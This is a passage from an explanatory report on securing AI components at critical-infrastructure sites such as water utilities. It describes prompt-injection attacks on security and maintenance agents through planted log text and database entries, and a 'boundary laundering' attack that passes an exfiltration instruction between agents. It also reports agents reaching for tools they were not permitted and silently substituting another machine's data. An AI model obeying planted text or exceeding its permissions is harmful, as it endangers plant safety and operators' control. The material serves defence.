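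3. Claude tried to prove the statement. When it found a bug, it could patch the code and try again.
4. A proof checker called Rocq verified the proof.

Step 4 means nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects any proof with a gap. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). People can't read that much, but they only need to check the statement being proved and the model of the computer, because Rocq can't check whether those are realistic.

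| What a proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| One entry point, used as in the fuzz test | The library's other functions, and other ways of using the same ones |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that cause none of these |
| A single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V computer running Linux with fixed memory | Other processors, programs with several threads, hardware faults and mistakes in the model |

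The third row matters most for physical processes. Suppose a library converts chlorine readings between units and returns a figure ten times too high. The proof still holds because the library exits normally, but the water is unsafe. Ruling out this error requires proving a stronger statement that describes the correct answer. OpenNET reported that Claude proved such a statement for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, showing that it follows the published standard.

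The last row limits how far the result applies to ordinary computers. Many of them use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux. Operators also need to know which version of a library a proof covers. If Claude had to patch a library first, the proof does not cover the unpatched copy at the water utility.

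#### A bug in proved software

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows what these limits mean in practice. AI agents had written a new version of zlib and proved it correct with Lean, another proof checker. One of the main theorems was that, for any data under 1 GB,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent was asked to attack a program, with the proofs and documentation removed to hide that the code was verified. After more than 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory flaws in the verified code. It did find a serious memory flaw in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. It also found that a small, malformed archive could crash the part of the program that opens archive files, which nobody had verified.

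The theorem above applies only to files that the program compressed itself, but an attacker can send a file that no legitimate program would produce. Someone has to think of that case and write a theorem that covers it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company sells help with this, but the zlib test supports their argument.

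The label "formally verified" is about as informative as "tested" unless an operator also knows which version the proof covers, what it proves and what it assumes. The operator can ask the supplier for these details.

### Detecting and investigating intrusions

It is harder to measure how well AI detects intruders than how well it finds software flaws. A crash confirms that a flaw is real, but a 3 am login to a control server could be an intruder or an engineer dealing with a burst pipe. It may take days to find out which, and sometimes nobody does.

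An AI detector can flag unusual events, and a language-model agent can then investigate each alarm by collecting related records, checking whose account was involved and writing a summary. The detector's accuracy can be misleading because real attacks are rare. Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 real ones.

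- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000.
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%.

At 10 minutes per alarm, checking the day's alarms would take about 168 hours, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Catching every malicious event instead of 99% would add only one true alarm every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would leave about 10 false alarms a day, and half of all alarms would then be real.

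The number of events matters as much as the rate. In Blakely's tests of industrial detectors, the same 0.1% rate was manageable because there were far fewer readings to check. A product that raises few alerts in a control room could overwhelm the staff of a large business network.

An agent that investigates alarms could reduce the work considerably. Suppose it dismisses 98% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. Staff would then have about 20 false alarms and 9.4 true ones to check a day, which takes five hours instead of 168. However, the agent would also dismiss a real alarm about once every two days. This may be acceptable if an intrusion usually sets off several alarms, since staff may still see the others. It is much less safe if the attacker can influence what the agent dismisses.

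#### Why not shut things down automatically?

An AI system can respond to an alarm in seconds, which is useful when some intruders gain privileged access within three hours. But if only 1% of alarms are real, 99% of automatic responses would be mistakes.

Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *D* the damage that a response prevents when the alarm is real, and *C* the damage it causes when the alarm is false. An automatic response is worthwhile on average only if

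*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *p* is 1%, *D* has to be more than 99 times *C*. That could easily be true for disconnecting an office laptop, which might stop ransomware and loses someone an hour's work if the alarm is false. It is much less likely for stopping a water pump, which can reduce pressure in the mains and let contaminated water in. Stopping a chemical process halfway can leave hot or unstable material in the equipment. Cutting a controller's network connection may also leave operators unable to see what the plant is doing.

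With 1,000 false alarms a day, a plant that stopped for every alarm would hardly run at all. Even the 20 left after the agent's review would be far too many. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to make the defence shut down the plant, without ever reaching a controller.

### Why are security agents attractive targets?

An AI security agent needs to read records from much of the network to investigate an alarm. To respond to one, it may also need permission to lock accounts, disconnect machines or change firewall rules. An attacker who can steer the agent therefore gains a level of access that few employees have.

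The agent also has to read text that attackers write, because logs can include the username in a failed login, the name of a file and the address of a requested web page. An intruder at a bank might leave a file whose name describes the activity as part of an approved security test. If the agent accepts this claim, it closes the alarm. The intruder might also plant text that blames a healthy payments server, to make the agent disconnect it.

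*LogJack* and *Poisoning the Watchtower*, described earlier, tested attacks that plant text in logs. The *ConfGuard* tests on a maintenance agent showed that altered telemetry (automatic readings from equipment) can mislead agents too. In those tests, checks based on how machines wear out worked much better than a defensive prompt.

Some claims in a log are easy to check, even though computer networks don't obey laws as simple as those of bearing wear. If a file name mentions an approved test, ordinary software could look for the test in a calendar that the intruder can't edit, and prevent the agent from closing the alarm unless the test is listed there. Software can also remove unexpected text from fields with a fixed format, such as times and network addresses. It can't safely remove every username or file name, because investigators may need them.

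Security software had a similar problem before language models. It has to read hostile files and network traffic, so a flaw in it gives attackers a way in. Anthropic's dashboard lists high-severity flaws in ClamAV, an antivirus program, and Suricata, which detects intrusions. Maintainers can patch those flaws, but prompt injection has no complete fix. An operator that adds an agent takes on the risk of prompt injection in addition to the risk of flaws in its security software.

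O'Shei (2026) points out in *Enterprise cyber adoption needs hands on the ground* that many utilities can't simply send live telemetry to an outside AI service, because they have strict limits on where data may go. Telemetry such as records of failed logins and network connections would also help an attacker who broke into the service. Running an open-weight model on site avoids both problems, but the open-weight models in the DeepMind tests were much easier to manipulate than Google's strongest model.

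### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The best argument that AI favours attackers is that it lowers the cost of attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that many organisations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce. AI agents weaken that protection by making small targets worth attacking, as in the earlier pump-controller example. Once inside a system, an agent can also read the victim's documents and adapt the attack, whereas a criminal might previously have sent everyone the same ransom demand.

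A defender can't rely on averages in the same way, because a hospital that blocks 499 attempts and misses one still has an intruder. Zhuo and colleagues argue that the safeguards on commercial models don't solve the problem either, because attackers can run open-weight models themselves and remove the safeguards.

The paper, from February 2026, proposes that defenders build AI agents that attack, keep them inside audited test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that only defend. It said AI agents might not routinely find unknown flaws. Anthropic's dashboard suggests that this was too cautious, though better flaw-finding helps attackers as well as defenders.

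The best argument that AI helps defenders is that they can search for flaws first and fix them permanently. A software company can run the strongest model on its own source code before release, while attackers often have to work from the finished product. Once the company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safe from it, however many times an attacker tries. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further, arguing that if AI makes proofs cheap enough, companies could rule out whole classes of flaw instead of racing to patch them one by one. Galois works on formal verification, so it would benefit from that shift, but the 123 libraries make the shift more plausible than it was a year ago.

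However, proofs don't help against a default password or a convincing phone call. Attackers reached the Siemens controllers partly through missing and default passwords, and even a perfectly verified controller would have let them in. Companies also keep writing new code, and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that AI-generated code can put vulnerable software into use faster, so the supply of flaws may not run out.

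The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different organisations. Suppose 1,000 utilities use the same remote-access product. AI finds a flaw in it, the vendor releases a fix and 900 utilities install it. Those 900 are safer than before, but the other 100 may be worse off, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix and AI makes it easy to find the utilities that still have it.

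AI will therefore probably favour defenders in well-maintained software, especially if proofs become routine. It now seems to favour attackers in old equipment that operators rarely update. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported is consistent with that, though it doesn't show how many attacks AI has prevented.

### The gap between software companies and small utilities

Gekker and colleagues observe that cost, distribution and a lack of organisational capacity can delay security measures even when a solution exists. These obstacles are greater for a small utility than for a company like Microsoft.

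Access is the easiest part to fix. The systems from DARPA's contest are open source, so a utility or its supplier can use them without an invitation from Anthropic or OpenAI. They may also be much cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and find only unimportant bugs. Trail of Bits makes one of the free alternatives, so his estimate is not neutral.

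Money is a harder problem, because a utility often can't decide on its own to spend more on technology. In *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, Mak (2026) explains that regulators may limit how much of the cost it can recover from customers. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met with power companies to offer them OpenAI's security services. The meetings came amid revelations about the role of OpenAI's products in a large cyberattack, Mak notes, so the utilities had reason to ask about the product's risks as well as its price.

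Even free tools need people to run them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations to look for flaws. Some organisations didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission. When OpenAI offered its GPT-6.2 Cyber model in December, it included engineers to help essential services install it. O'Shei sees this as recognition that a capable model isn't enough.

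Infrastructure operators often have customised equipment and struggle to test patches on it, if they can patch it at all. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, said that conversations with these operators often turn to the tools' ability to validate patches. This ability could be more useful to a utility than another list of flaws. But a validation tool still needs a realistic copy of the equipment to test on, and a small utility may have only one controller of each kind, all of them in use.

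Several proposals would give small utilities people as well as software. In CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky call for federally supported, hands-on help for smaller water systems. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, recommends that US policy support AI-enabled defences in operational technology, as well as stronger basic security and the ability to keep operating during disruption.

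The hypothetical water utility should start with basic security. An engineer shared among ten small utilities could list their devices, remove forgotten modems, change default passwords and install important updates. Then an AI tool that sorts alerts on the business network would have fewer entry points to monitor, and the engineer could respond when it found something.

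## How should an AI component's connections and permissions be limited?

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so an operator has to plan for successful attacks. It is safest to assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Hardware and ordinary software outside the model should keep that output from causing serious harm.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the model an "untrusted component" and argues that security must not rely only on the model's good behaviour. A model that resists manipulation still helps, because it leaves less for the other defences to stop.

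Operating systems restrict what each program can do because any program could be hostile. A program on your laptop, for example, can't read another program's memory without permission. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that AI agents gained many of an operating system's functions within three years, but were built on the assumption that the model cooperates. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. Some of the agents' security rules are only sentences in a file that the model reads, so later text can override them.

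A prompt that tells the water utility's assistant never to change a pump setting therefore doesn't guarantee that it won't. If the assistant has no network route to the controllers and no account on them, it can't change a setting, whatever the model writes.

### What does bounded deployment limit?

Bounded deployment, as Thapa and colleagues call it, limits an AI component's authority, its connections and the harm it can do. These limits restrict both a misled component and an outside intruder, as the example of the water utility's assistant shows.

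| Measure | If planted text misleads the assistant | If an intruder steals the assistant's login |
|---|---|---|
| One-way copies of plant data | Bad output has no network route to a pump | The login gives no route into the plant network |
| Read-only access to records | The assistant can give bad advice but can't alter the records | The intruder can read the records but can't falsify them |
| A short list of tools | The assistant can't send email if email isn't on the list | The intruder gets the same short list |
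| Human approval of orders | Someone can refuse a strange order | The intruder also has to deceive a person |
| Saved copies of settings and documents | Staff can undo a bad change | Staff can restore what the intruder altered |

These measures don't depend on the reason for a request, so a one-way link blocks a command whether a model sent it by mistake or a criminal sent it deliberately.

None of them stops a technician from acting on bad advice, which is one reason plants also need limits on the physical process itself.

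### Sending data out instead of letting the AI in

The assistant needs pump readings, and the most convenient way to supply them is to give the vendor's cloud service a standing login to the plant's historian. But the utility's firewall then has to accept outside connections at all hours, and an intruder who breaks into the vendor's cloud can use the same login to enter the plant network at level 3, just above the operators' screens.

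Alternatively, the plant can send the data out:

1. Every five minutes, a computer on the plant network copies new vibration readings to a staging server.
2. The staging server sits in a "demilitarised zone" (DMZ), a small separate network between the plant and the business. It logs each transfer and discards any data that isn't on an agreed list.
3. The assistant reads the copies on the staging server. It has no login on the plant network.

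CISA's joint guidance from December 2025 recommends this kind of design. It favors "push-based or brokered architectures", in which the plant sends data out or an intermediary passes it on, so that the AI system never has persistent access to the plant. When data must reach business networks, the guidance calls for one-way transfer and staging areas that keep an audit record.

A firewall can enforce the one-way rule, but only if it is configured correctly. A data diode enforces the rule in hardware, typically with an optical fibre that has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back. Even an attacker who controls the whole business network can't send a command through it.

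The diode protects only its own link. The contractor's modem would still bypass it, and so would an infected USB stick carried into the plant.

One-way transfer also doesn't keep the exported data secret. CISA advises operators to prioritize protecting engineering data such as network diagrams and equipment lists, which stay useful to attackers for years. The assistant can diagnose a worn bearing without a network diagram, so the utility shouldn't export one. The utility could also send hourly summaries instead of every reading, if the summaries are detailed enough for the diagnosis.

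### Zero trust on a plant network

Some connections have to go into the plant, because engineers install updates, contractors repair equipment remotely, and an AI that controls a process has to send it commands. Zero trust is an approach to limiting these connections. It assumes that an intruder has already got in somewhere, so the system checks identity, circumstances and risk before granting access, even when a request comes from the right network.

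CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other federal bodies, warns that applying the office version wholesale to a plant is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many old controllers can't check who is giving them a command, and an ordinary network scan can knock some of them offline. The guide therefore puts much of the protection around the controllers:

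- Remote users enter through a jump host, a hardened computer in the DMZ that can require a second proof of identity even if the controller can't. The December guidance says that new connections for AI systems should also use the existing DMZ or jump host.
- Vendors get "just-in-time" access, which opens for a maintenance window and then closes. A vendor repairing the pump model on Tuesday afternoon might get two hours.
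- Plant accounts are separate from office accounts. An intruder who steals an administrator's password on the business network then can't use it in the plant.
- Permissions can apply to a single value inside a PLC. An AI tool could read pump 4's vibration but have no right to change the temperature at which the pump stops.

Plants also need "break-glass" accounts, which let staff bypass the normal checks in an emergency. These accounts are attractive to attackers, so CISA recommends short lifespans and strict auditing. An AI agent shouldn't have one, because the accounts are meant to let a responsible person override the limits.

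### What do the limits on connections cost?

The five-minute transfers delay a diagnosis by up to five minutes. This hardly matters for pump maintenance, because bearings usually wear out over weeks. But software that steadies a grid's frequency may have to act within a second, and must also send commands back. Such software needs to run inside the plant network, where a one-way link can't contain it, so its permissions matter more.

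The operator also loses some functions. If the assistant needs more frequent readings from pump 4's sensor for ten minutes, it has to ask a technician because it can't change the sampling rate itself. The vendor can't log in at will to fix the model. Updates still need a way in. For security software, CISA suggests a staging server in the DMZ that downloads updates and passes them to the plant, so that plant machines never contact the vendor directly. A corrupted update could still get in through this controlled route.

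Pushing data out doesn't end the plant's dependence on a cloud supplier either, because the assistant stops working if the vendor's service goes down. The December guidance tells operators to ask whether a product can run on site or without a constant connection, and to keep a way of returning to ordinary automation or manual work. But CISA says the move to the cloud has made it harder to buy on-site-only security software for individual machines.

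An operator could run an open-weight model on its own servers. In the tests described earlier, such models were much easier to manipulate than Google's strongest model, but that matters less if the model can only read copies of pump data and draft advice.

Slow approvals can also encourage people to get around the limits. CISA warns that staff may set up unapproved systems if just-in-time access isn't granted promptly. The water utility's modem could easily have started this way, since a contractor who has to wait two days for permission to look at a broken pump has a good reason to install one.

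### Whose permissions should an agent use?

If the utility's assistant becomes an agent and logs in as the maintenance chief, the records may show that the chief ordered a $40,000 pump at 3 am when the agent actually ordered it. Giving the agent its own powerful account could instead let trainees ask it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do. Security teams also need to know on whose behalf the agent is acting. CISA's December guidance says that logs should identify an AI system separately from people and other machines.

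In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued separate guidance on agents. The risks it names include privilege escalation (gaining more access than intended) and gaps in accountability. According to TechInformed, the agencies tell organisations to start with low-risk tasks and not give agents broad access. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities, though one co-author's company sells tools for overseeing agents.

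#### Five layers of permission

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind at Microsoft, where more than 20 AI agents help run the network equipment in hundreds of data centres. A cloud network differs from a water plant, but one wrong setting on a network device can lead to an outage for millions of users.

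The system has five layers of permission, each narrower than the one before.

| Layer | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Platform | Who can use the system at all | Only members of a security group |
| 2. Tool | Which services an agent can use | The network-map service, but not the service that reaches devices |
| 3. Function | Which operations it can carry out | Looking up a device, but not changing its configuration |
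| 4. Parameter | Which values it can enter | No environment whose name begins with "prod", for production |
| 5. Context | When it can act, and on how much | Only during an active incident, on at most 10 devices |

Each request carries the identity of the person who delegated the task, the identity of the agent, and details of the situation, such as the incident that prompted it. The agent can do only what all three allow:

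effective access = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the situation permits

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. For example, say an engineer can read and change settings at sites A and B. The agent can read settings at sites A, B and C, and the current incident allows reading and changing settings at site B. The only permission in all three sets is reading settings at site B.

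An overlap of permissions can never be larger than any of the sets that form it, so the trainee gains no extra power by asking an agent for help. An attacker who steers an agent working for a senior engineer is still held to the agent's own limits. But if the attacker steals the engineer's login and uses it directly, those limits no longer apply.

#### One request to change a setting

Suppose one of these agents is investigating a faulty network switch for an engineer on call. The incident description contains text that an attacker planted, and the agent asks to change the switch's configuration. The authorisation software makes its checks in this order:

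1. **Identity.** The engineer's login is current and the agent's identity is valid, so the request passes.
2. **Platform.** The required group membership is in place, so the request passes.
3. **Tool.** The agent can use the service that reaches switches, so the request passes.
4. **Function.** The agent's role allows it to read configurations but not to change them. The software refuses the request.

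If a request passed the function check, the software would still check its values and the situation. More persuasive planted text wouldn't have helped the attacker, because the software compares the request with a list and ignores the agent's reasons.

Sometimes the switch does need a new setting. The agent can then hand the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Playbooks can have limited permission to make changes because the same inputs always produce the same steps. Configuration changes need extra access, which lasts at most eight hours and which agents can use only through a playbook. The riskiest changes need approval from several people each time, and an agent can't start the approval process.

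This narrows the attacker's options from any command the device accepts to the playbooks the agent can call. Microsoft has more than 60 such playbooks. Planted text might still cause the agent to choose the wrong one and restart a healthy switch, so a playbook should check the facts independently. At the water utility, a playbook for restarting pump 4 could first confirm that pump 5 is running and that the tank is at least half full, using readings the agent can't edit.

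#### Eight months of use

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes to data or settings in eight months of use. The system blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts that it detected. It refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and the average check took 3.2 milliseconds, so the checks needn't slow an agent down noticeably.

Most refusals happened at the parameter layer, where an agent was allowed to use a function but made too broad a request. Agents also regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set because they hallucinated abilities they didn't have. The limits are therefore useful even when nobody is attacking the system.

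The clean record is weaker evidence of protection against attacks. By design, agents had no permission to write to network devices or the platform's core services. The result suggests the software enforced this rule, but Malik and colleagues report no test against a determined attacker. The 47 attempts include only those the system detected, and the paper doesn't separate attacks from agents' mistakes. Agents could also write to some monitoring and office systems, so an attacker could have tried to misuse the permissions agents did have.

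The paper is also inconsistent about how heavily Microsoft used the system. Its abstract mentions thousands of operations a day, while its table of results gives 450 daily agent operations. The larger figure may include playbooks, but the paper doesn't say so. The difference matters to anyone planning a similar system, because if 0.3% of operations are wrongly refused, staff would have to sort out one or two cases a day at 450 operations, but 15 at 5,000.

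Malik and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. The person who delegates a task must have an active session, which is awkward when an agent is dealing with a fault at 3 am. The parameter rules match patterns in text, so they can block names that begin with "prod" but can't express every rule an engineer would want, such as "never stop both pumps at once".

The teams that run each tool also write its access policy. This cut the typical time to change a policy from 5.3 days to 0.8 days, but it relies on every team knowing enough about security. A small utility has no such teams, but it has far fewer tools. Its whole policy might be that the assistant can only read three folders and draft work orders.

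### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. If it is allowed to email suppliers, text inserted by an attacker may get it to send them the plant's maintenance records. Some designs therefore also limit how untrusted text can influence an agent's choice of action.

#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which is simple enough to apply on paper, recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent usually needs all three, and the water utility could remove any one of them.

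| Property removed | What the assistant becomes | What the utility loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only documents that staff have approved | New bulletins have to wait for review |
| Sensitive access | It searches public manuals but not the plant's records | Its advice ignores the pump's history |
| Changes and outside communication | It answers questions and drafts work orders for a person to send | Staff have to check and send every order |

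The last option probably suits the utility best, because a technician should read the work order anyway. Outside communication includes some actions that look harmless. For example, an agent can leak a password by visiting a web address that contains it, so Meta suggests blocking addresses the agent has made up.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta says a person should approve the agent's actions, or the operator should have another reliable check. Meta gives no measurements of how well the rule works and warns that people may approve requests without reading them.

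The rule also doesn't aim to prevent false information in an agent's answers, which Meta treats as a less serious result of prompt injection. In a plant, false information can be very serious. An assistant that can't change anything satisfies the rule but can still pass on the false torque figure from a forged bulletin.

#### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts, which would work as follows if a technician asked for a summary of a new pump bulletin and wanted it sent to the maintenance chief:

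1. A "privileged" model sees the technician's request but not the bulletin. It writes a short program: fetch the bulletin, have it summarised, and send the summary to the chief.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the bulletin and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the operator's security policy before each use of a tool.

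If the bulletin contains an instruction to email the plant's records to a stranger, the instruction won't be carried out, because the program has no step for doing so. The planted text can't add a new action, but it can still corrupt the summary or influence which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program alerts the chief only when a bulletin is urgent, the planted text could affect whether the alert is sent.

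The protection is strong in tests, but it makes agents less useful. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30% of its ordinary tasks, less than half the rate of an undefended agent. Among the ten defences in *AutoDojo*, CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

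*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* is more favourable, saying that CaMeL maintains comparable task performance. Model strength probably explains part of the disagreement, because writing a complete plan in advance is hard. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) measured the loss on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so newer models may lose less.

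Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If a bulletin refers to relevant figures in another document, an ordinary agent can open that document, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for it.

Another failure, more worrying in a plant, occurred when some agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar instead. The program that requested the data sometimes continued without detecting the substitution. A technician might then get a confident answer about pump 4 based on readings from pump 5. A simple check that the machine's name and the dates match the request would catch many of these errors.

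#### Is the loss of usefulness worth it?

Filters that look for malicious text can interfere with an agent's ordinary work more than restricting its tools does. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of adaptive attacks got through. Agents using the filter also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because it removed harmless text that they needed. Progent, the tool-restricting defence described earlier, lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points.

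The wording of a request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified the whole task and 54% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on the list at this web address". Operators can reduce the risk by writing narrower requests, such as "copy the part number from this bulletin into a draft order".

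CaMeL makes most sense for agents that both read outside text and can do something costly, such as ordering parts or paying invoices. For these agents, a drop of about 13 percentage points in the share of tasks completed may be acceptable, since staff can do the remaining tasks by hand. CaMeL adds little to an assistant that only answers questions, because an attacker has no actions to redirect.

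### When one agent's output feeds another

These protections can fail when agents work together, even if every agent has them. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL. One searched a database, one sent messages, and a coordinator assigned tasks to both. A user asked the coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

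The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into a written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They prove that whenever agent X reads something an attacker can influence and can include it in a request to agent Y, the attacker can influence the plan that Y bases on that request. The proof assumes that agents can pass on what they find, which is the usual reason for connecting them.

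Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. Ordinary software stops an agent from putting anything it got from a tool into the instruction channel.

| Protection | Average attack success | Average further loss of completed industrial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | None |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points |
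| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 3.2 percentage points more |

The attack figures come from a separate set of office, banking and travel tasks, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. Every attack that got past CaMeL when it was applied to individual agents used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. But the attacks weren't especially strong. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

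The proof that multi-CaMeL works covers only agents in a hierarchy, where each one takes requests from a single superior, and not agents that talk as equals, share a memory or pass work around in a loop. The software that tracks data can also miss indirect influence. For example, it may label a value as trusted even though untrusted text decided whether the program set that value. Malik and colleagues list the same general problem among the limits of Microsoft's system, because their policies apply to each agent separately.

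Even perfect tracking enforces only the policy as written. A policy might let an agent order any part from an approved supplier when the utility meant to allow only parts that fit its pumps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that checking whether a policy captures what people intended is an open research problem.

False facts can also pass through the data channel. If a forged bulletin names the wrong bearing, multi-CaMeL can stop a purchasing agent from following instructions in the bulletin, but the agent may still buy the wrong bearing.

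For many jobs, the utility can avoid the problem by connecting the agents through a form instead of free text. The maintenance assistant would fill in a part number, a quantity and a pump number. Ordinary software would then check that the part fits the pump according to the utility's own equipment list, and that the quantity is no more than two. None of the bulletin's wording would reach the purchasing system. With a form that simple, the utility may not need an AI agent for purchasing.

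## What keeps a physical process safe when the AI fails or is compromised?

An AI component can cause harm with an action it is permitted to take. Suppose the hypothetical water utility adds a scheduler, an AI component that fills a storage tank when electricity is cheap. The scheduler needs permission to run the pumps, so no permission rule can stop it from overfilling the tank. Something else has to be able to stop the pumps, whether the scheduler is faulty or an attacker controls it.

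### Safety instrumented systems

Industrial plants faced this problem long before AI, because ordinary controllers can fail too. Many plants have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. A sensor takes the measurement, a small dedicated controller compares it with the limit, and a valve or power switch carries out the response. On the utility's tank, the system might cut power to the pumps when the water gets too high.

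Such a system may go years without acting. It is not designed to run the process efficiently, so its rules can be short enough for engineers to check every one.

### Runtime assurance

A safety instrumented system usually stops the process. Runtime assurance is a related method that can keep the process running, by handing control from a complex controller to a simpler one before anything goes wrong. Its best-known form is Simplex, which researchers developed in the 1990s for process control, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has three parts:

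- **The advanced controller** runs the process most of the time. It can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.
- **The baseline controller** is a simple fallback that engineers have verified in advance.
- **The decision module** monitors the process and decides which of the two is in control. Engineers verify this too.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the job as well as the advanced controller. The utility's scheduler might save money by predicting demand and electricity prices, while its fallback only closes the inlet valve.

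The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent harm. *Certified Control* (2021), which applies the idea to self-driving cars, calls the states from which the fallback can always recover the "recovery region". The module switches at the edge of that region, which lies inside the safety limit because water keeps flowing while a valve closes, just as a car keeps moving while it brakes.

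#### A worked example: the storage tank

The water level in the utility's tank is 4.0 m and must not go above 5.0 m. With every pump running and nobody using water, the level rises by 0.01 m per second. The fallback takes 25 seconds to stop the inflow completely.

Let *x* be the measured level, *L* the limit, *v* the fastest possible rise, *T* the time the fallback needs and *e* the largest sensor error. The decision module switches to the fallback when

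*x* ≥ *L* − *vT* − *e*.

The system switches to the fallback when the measured level, plus the most it could still rise, plus the largest possible sensor error, reaches the 5 m limit. The level can rise 0.25 m in 25 seconds, so with a perfect sensor the fallback must act by 4.75 m. If the sensor can read 0.05 m too low, the fallback must act by a reading of 4.70 m.

| Response | Time needed | Possible rise | Latest start with a perfect sensor | Latest start with a 0.05 m error |
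|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fallback | 25 seconds | 0.25 m | 4.75 m | 4.70 m |
| Person | 120 seconds | 1.20 m | 3.80 m | 3.75 m |

Even if the alarm sounded at 4.0 m, a person who needs 120 seconds to notice it, understand it and stop the pumps would be too late, because the water could reach 5.2 m by then. The utility could set the alarm at 3.75 m instead, but then it would go off whenever the tank was three-quarters full, and staff would soon ignore it.

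The decision module must also allow for the time between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest rate of change and the length of the time step. If the utility's decision module reads the level every 2 seconds, the water can rise another 0.02 m before the next reading, so the threshold falls to 4.68 m.

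#### What can make the calculation wrong?

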